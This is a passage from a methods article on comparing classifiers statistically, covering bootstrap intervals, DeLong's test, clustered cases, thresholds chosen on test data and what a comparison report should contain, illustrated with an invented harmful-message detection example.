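Refitting inside each resample can change the verdict. In the invented example, A only just meets the 5% limit on false positives. In nearly half of all resamples, its top row will hold more than 5% of the harmless messages, and A will have to flag nothing. B has more room under the limit and will lose its threshold in only about 3% of resamples. A bootstrap that kept A's threshold at 0.70 would report a recall of 40% with a standard error of 3.5 points, and nobody would notice how fragile it is. (Someone testing a finished product with a frozen map and threshold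 should leave them alone, because the question is then how that product performs.)

If the interval excludes zero, chance in the choice of cases is unlikely to explain the lead. If it includes zero, the models may still differ. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists "no effect" among the common misreadings of such an interval. For example, an interval from −1 to 12 points of recall is compatible with both a tie and a lead that would matter a great deal.

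Running a significance test on the resampled differences is a mistake because they aren't new observations. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* applied a Wilcoxon test to 1,000 of them and reported p < 0.001 for one model's lead over another, although that model won in only 741 of the resamples. Interpreting the same resamples in the usual way gives a p-value of about 0.5 and an interval that includes zero. With 10,000 resamples, the Wilcoxon p-value would have been even smaller, even though the number of patients was the same.

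### DeLong's test

For AUROC alone, DeLong's test gives an answer without resampling. For each positive case, it takes the share of negatives that the case outranks. For each negative, it takes the share of positives that outrank it, with ties counting half in both. In A's top row, each positive outranks 97.5% of the negatives, while in the bottom row each outranks 22.5%. The variance of the AUROC is then roughly

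variance of the positives' shares / number of positives + variance of the negatives' shares / number of negatives

The variance of A's AUROC is 0.0458/200 + 0.0389/800 = 0.00028, so its standard error is 0.017. B's standard error is 0.013. More than 80% of A's variance comes from the 200 positives, so labelling more harmless messages would hardly reduce it. The test estimates the covariance between the two AUROCs from how the models' shares vary together over the same cases. It then divides the difference in AUROC by the standard error of that difference, and a result beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. *powerROC* (2025) uses the same theory to calculate how many cases a comparison needs.

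*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (Chen, Samuelson and colleagues, 2013) explains that the test is for comparing two finished models on cases not used to build them, and that it accounts only for chance variation in the test sample. Used this way, it works well in simulations. With 100 to 300 cases and two equally good models, it found a false difference 4.4% to 5.4% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

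DeLong's test does not account for the variation that comes from retraining a model. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, compared equally good models by tenfold cross-validation, which trains a new model for each tenth of the data. DeLong's test falsely detected a difference 21% of the time, and 77% of the time when they repeated the cross-validation 30 times. Cross-fitted recalibration maps cause the same problem, though probably to a much smaller degree when each fold refits only one or two numbers. Testing AUROC on the raw scores, before recalibration, avoids this. DeLong's test also does not compare calibration or recall at a threshold, so those comparisons need the bootstrap.

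DeLong's test has one version for two models scored on the same cases and another for separate sets of cases. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin cancer models, explains this correctly but reports swapping the two versions, using the one for separate cases to compare different models on the same patients. That may be an error in the write-up. If not, the comparisons between models were probably too likely to miss real differences.

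### Related cases and several models

All these methods need adjusting when cases come in groups, such as several questions about one document. If each document has k questions and the results within a document have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as large as for independent questions. With ten questions per document and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 270 independent ones. For a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between the differences in the two models' results, which may be small if both models do badly on the same documents.

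Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which repeats each maths question in several languages, and 1.1 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

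A bootstrap can account for related cases within a document by resampling whole documents, as the Python library *evalci* (2026) does. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) treated each image as a separate case in its main tests, although one exam produces several images of the same woman, so its intervals are probably too narrow. It also chose one threshold using the baseline model and applied it to all the others, so its comparison of error rates mixes differences in how well the models rank cases with differences in the scale of their probabilities.

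Comparing more than two models raises the chance of a false finding. Five equally good models make ten pairs, and if the ten tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time. *evalci* offers Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next by nine and so on. The correction counts every pair, including those the user doesn't plan to report.

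### Thresholds chosen on the test set

No significance test removes the bias that comes from choosing a threshold and evaluating it on the same data. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They treated 44,503 participants from 100 studies as the whole population and drew 1,000 samples of each of several sizes. In each sample, they picked the threshold with the largest Youden's J and computed its recall on the same people. This overstated recall by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100, 4.9 in samples of 200, 2.2 in samples of 500 and 1.8 in samples of 1,000. About 10% of the participants had depression, so a sample of 100 included around ten people with the condition.

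The bias partly cancels in a comparison of two models if the evaluator tuned both thresholds the same way. It doesn't cancel if one model is a product with a fixed threshold, because only the other model's measured performance is inflated. A model with hundreds of distinct scores also has more thresholds to choose from than one with six, so tuning probably inflates its measured performance more.

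### What the report should contain

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot showing the scores for positive and negative cases separately, and a measure of usefulness such as *net benefit* for any medical prediction model. Net benefit is the share of cases that are true positives, minus the share that are false positives multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the probability threshold that reflects how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, t is 1/3 and each false alarm counts half. A's net benefit is then (130 − 60)/1,000 = 0.070 and B's is (155 − 50)/1,000 = 0.105. B's lead is equivalent to catching 35 more harmful messages per 1,000 with no extra false alarms.

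Van Calster and colleagues consider proper scores optional for judging one model but more useful for comparing several. When the models are on different scales, the report should give these scores for both the raw and the recalibrated probabilities. It should also state each model's threshold, both error rates at that threshold, and whether the threshold applies to raw or recalibrated probabilities. Recalibrating ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, left its AUROC at 0.911, but at the same 10% threshold recall rose from 95.4% to 98.4% and the false positive rate from 35.7% to 58.5%.

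An ROC curve doesn't supply this information unless someone marks the thresholds on it. Verbakel, Steyerberg and colleagues (2020), in *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 1*, a paper that Van Calster co-wrote, found that 52 of 86 validation studies showed curves without any. They simulated a model with one marker of disease and another with two. The second model's curve lies above the first's everywhere, so a reader would expect it to do better on both error rates. Their settings imply the following at a risk threshold of 20%:

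| | AUROC | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marker | 0.71 | 98% | 91% |
| Two markers | 0.79 | 96% | 75% |

The better model misses more sick patients at this threshold, although both models are perfectly calibrated. Verbakel and colleagues prefer a *classification plot*, which shows the true and false positive rates against the threshold. They also object to comparing models at equal false positive rates, because the two models then define "high risk" differently. That objection holds when the risks are calibrated and the relative harm of each type of error is known. But when raw scores are on different scales, the same threshold means a different risk for each model, so a classification plot should use recalibrated scores. An ROC curve marked with each model's own thresholds works on any scale.

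The report should also identify the data used to set the thresholds, and give the error rates on both those data and the test data. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that AUROC alone can hide a threshold that has stopped working.

For the invented example, the report could look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| How the scores arose | Invented, five levels | Invented, five levels |
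| Cases and base rate | 1,000, 0.20 | Same cases |
| Lowest and highest score | 0.05, 0.70 | 0.02, 0.30 |
| Mean score of positives, negatives | 0.43, 0.15 | 0.23, 0.07 |
| AUROC (95% interval) | 0.820 (0.787–0.853) | 0.891 (0.865–0.917) |
| Brier score, raw | 0.118 | 0.129 |
| Brier score, Platt scaling | 0.118 | 0.093 |
| Log loss, raw | 0.380 | 0.387 |
| Log loss, Platt scaling | 0.380 | 0.308 |
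| Raw threshold for at most 5% false positives | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| True and false positive rates there | 40.0%, 5.0% | 55.0%, 3.8% |
| Raw threshold if a miss is twice as bad | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| True and false positive rates there | 65.0%, 15.0% | 77.5%, 12.5% |
| Net benefit there | 0.070 | 0.105 |
| Data for maps and thresholds | Same 1,000 cases | Same 1,000 cases |

B's lead in AUROC is 0.071, with an interval of 0.029 to 0.112 if the two results are treated as independent. A paired interval would almost certainly be narrower. Without held-out data, results that depend on maps and thresholds are somewhat too favourable. With real models, the first row would give the version, prompt and elicitation method, and the score rows would include histograms.

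### Judging a comparison with gaps

Few published comparisons include all of this. Zeng and colleagues found that 54% of 1,875 model-comparison studies in leading journals did not clearly report any test or interval.

If a paper gives only error rates at one shared threshold, a model that catches more positives *and* raises fewer false alarms is still the better one at that threshold. If it catches more positives but also raises more false alarms, as A does at 0.5, either model could be the better ranker. A reader can't make this comparison from accuracy or F1 alone. If a paper doesn't report how it chose its thresholds, a prudent reader assumes they came from the test set and ignores leads of a few points, especially when positives are scarce.

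Missing confidence intervals are easier to make up for. The standard error of a rate p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). At the 5% limit, B's recall of 55% and A's of 40% each have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the standard error of their difference, ignoring pairing, is about 4.9 points. B's 15-point lead is three times that, which is convincing for fixed thresholds even without pairing. If the lead were only 1.5 times its standard error, the right conclusion would be "unknown" rather than "tied", because a paired test might still find a difference.

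Recalibration may fix a poor raw Brier score, but no similar correction can make results from different datasets comparable. Van Calster and colleagues advise against comparing models using such results.

The simplest way to fill the gaps is to ask for a file with one row per case, giving its label, its group and each model's raw score. Van Calster and colleagues published the estimated risk and the outcome for all 894 women in their ADNEX example. A similar file with two models' scores would let another evaluator redo the whole comparison.
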